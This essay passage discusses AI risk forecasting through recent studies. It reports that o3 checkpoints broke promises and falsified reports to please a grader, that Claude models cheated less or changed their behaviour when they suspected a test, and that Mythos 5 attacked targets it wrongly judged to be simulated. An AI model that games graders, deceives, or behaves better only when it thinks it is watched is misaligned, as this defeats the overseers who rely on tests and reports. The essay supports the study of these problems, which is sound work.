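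### A trait that grew during training

For part of its training, a model attempts tasks and an automated grader scores its work. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do whatever the grader rewards. Its behaviour looks the same either way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell which one a model has learned. Their team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

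1. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a single training run. The run included no safety training.
2. They made two copies of each version and trained both further on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents claimed the reverse.
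3. They gave both copies a coding assignment in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. To finish the assignment, it had to break the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
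| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was much more responsive to what it believed the grader wanted. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it was more honest than the early version, breaking promises 9% of the time instead of 24%. A developer who made it obvious that they were testing for honesty could therefore have concluded that training had improved the model.

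A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result. The researchers also used 14 coding tests to see whose taste the model followed on harmless matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average, later versions sided with the grader more, but on two of the four main tests the increase was smaller and less certain. Customers never used these versions, so the results are only weak evidence about how common the trait is in finished products.

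People who expect catastrophe can point to this as a case in which more training produced more of something the developers didn't want. It also complicates an argument by Barnett and colleagues, that developers get what they train for because AI training adjusts every connection in the network, whereas evolution could shape human motives only crudely, through genes. In a sense OpenAI did get what it trained for, because the training rewarded whatever the grader scored highly, but that wasn't quite what anyone intended.

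The usual remedy may also fail. Developers can add examples in which the action that pleases the grader is not the right one, but a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will still score well on them. Højmark and colleagues warn that nobody knows how such a model would behave with no grader present.

The experiment is just as useful to people on the fast-continuous side. The trait grew gradually, and researchers found and measured it in a model far too weak to take over the world. That is how Christiano and Barak expect people to learn about alignment. However, the researchers are still looking for ways to remove the trait.

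### Models that suspect a test

Results like these are useful only if a model behaves in tests roughly as it does elsewhere. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation.

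Mythos 5.2 can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it. If it considered this just as often during ordinary work, it might have no good way to tell when it could safely misbehave, and the figure would be less worrying. The suspicion matters if it changes the model's behaviour.

Anthropic has some evidence that a model's awareness of being tested affects what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the company's automated audits, in which investigators looked for signs of this awareness inside the model as well as in its words. They linked it to a definite choice or action in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic reveals almost nothing about which way the choices changed, or by how much.

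In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured the effect directly in a small outside experiment, which gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a sentence telling them the task was part of a test of their behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the sentence | Cheated with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
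| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated less than the older one, but the last column alone makes the improvement look much larger than it was, as if the model had almost stopped cheating. peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and tested only one artificial task.

If suspicion does change behaviour, the 96% figure greatly reduces how much a developer can learn from test runs. Suppose a model completes 1,000 runs without misbehaving. If all the runs were informative, the developer could be 95% confident that the model misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time. If the model suspected a test in 960 of them, only 40 would show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one, and the same calculation would rule out only rates above about 7%. Even that limit may be too low, because the 40 runs may be unusual in other ways.

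Bad behaviour in tests loses less of its value as evidence. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's hacking test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model thinks it is in a simulation.

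This gives Yudkowsky and Soares a much better reason to discount successes than they had when Sydney was the main example. They can now name the condition that changes, whether the model thinks anyone is testing it, and cite an experiment in which it mattered. Shlegeris's main worry was similar.

The fast-continuous side also gets some support. In Anthropic's audits, the effect of test awareness grew over several models and was visible well before any of them could take over. Researchers can also try to work around test awareness. Højmark and colleagues trained false beliefs into their models instead of stating them in the instructions, partly because a capable model might recognise a stated claim as a test. Such methods keep some of the value of testing, as long as they improve at least as fast as models' ability to recognise tests.

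### What a factual mistake costs

A mistake about current AI weakens an argument for or against catastrophe much more if the argument assumes continuous progress. People who expect fast but continuous progress predict each generation of AI from the one before, so an early error affects every later prediction. People who expect a jump think the dangerous AI will come after a break in progress, so their forecast never depended much on facts about earlier systems.

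One way to picture this is as a weighted average:

forecast = w × (what current AI shows) + (1 − w) × (what theory suggests)

where w is the weight that someone gives to current AI. Say that developers appear to fix 90% of the faults they discover, but the true figure is 60%, because some of the fixes only taught models to recognise tests. For someone on the fast-continuous side with a w of 0.8, correcting the mistake lowers the forecast by 24 percentage points. For someone on the jump side with a w of 0.1, it lowers it by 3.

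Anthropic reasons largely in the first way. Its *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think that the company's new models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment. The report lists several limitations, including that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

A forecast based on current AI systems should change when the facts about those systems change. For example, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after the disclosures about models' behaviour in hacking tests. Someone who had always expected a sudden jump in AI progress would have had little reason to revise their forecast.

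The company and AISI also disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum gives the two possible explanations as improved training and awareness of being tested. The difference matters a great deal on the fast-continuous view, because improved training would mean developers have had one more generation of successful practice, while test awareness would mean they have had less practice than they think. In the second case, the good results may also make them careless.

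Kraus points out that in Yudkowsky and Soares's story about Sable, the AI can solve the Riemann hypothesis, yet its developer does no real safety testing and no country meaningfully regulates AI. In 2026, by contrast, Anthropic published long risk reports and a government institute tested models before their release. These inaccuracies hardly matter if the story only illustrates what a superintelligence might do after a sudden jump, but they matter a great deal if it illustrates how people could fail during gradual progress, because the outcome then depends on what developers and governments notice along the way.

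Yudkowsky and Soares say their argument doesn't need a jump. If they are right, they have to describe current AI as accurately as their opponents do, and a book that describes Sydney should also have described what developers did about it.
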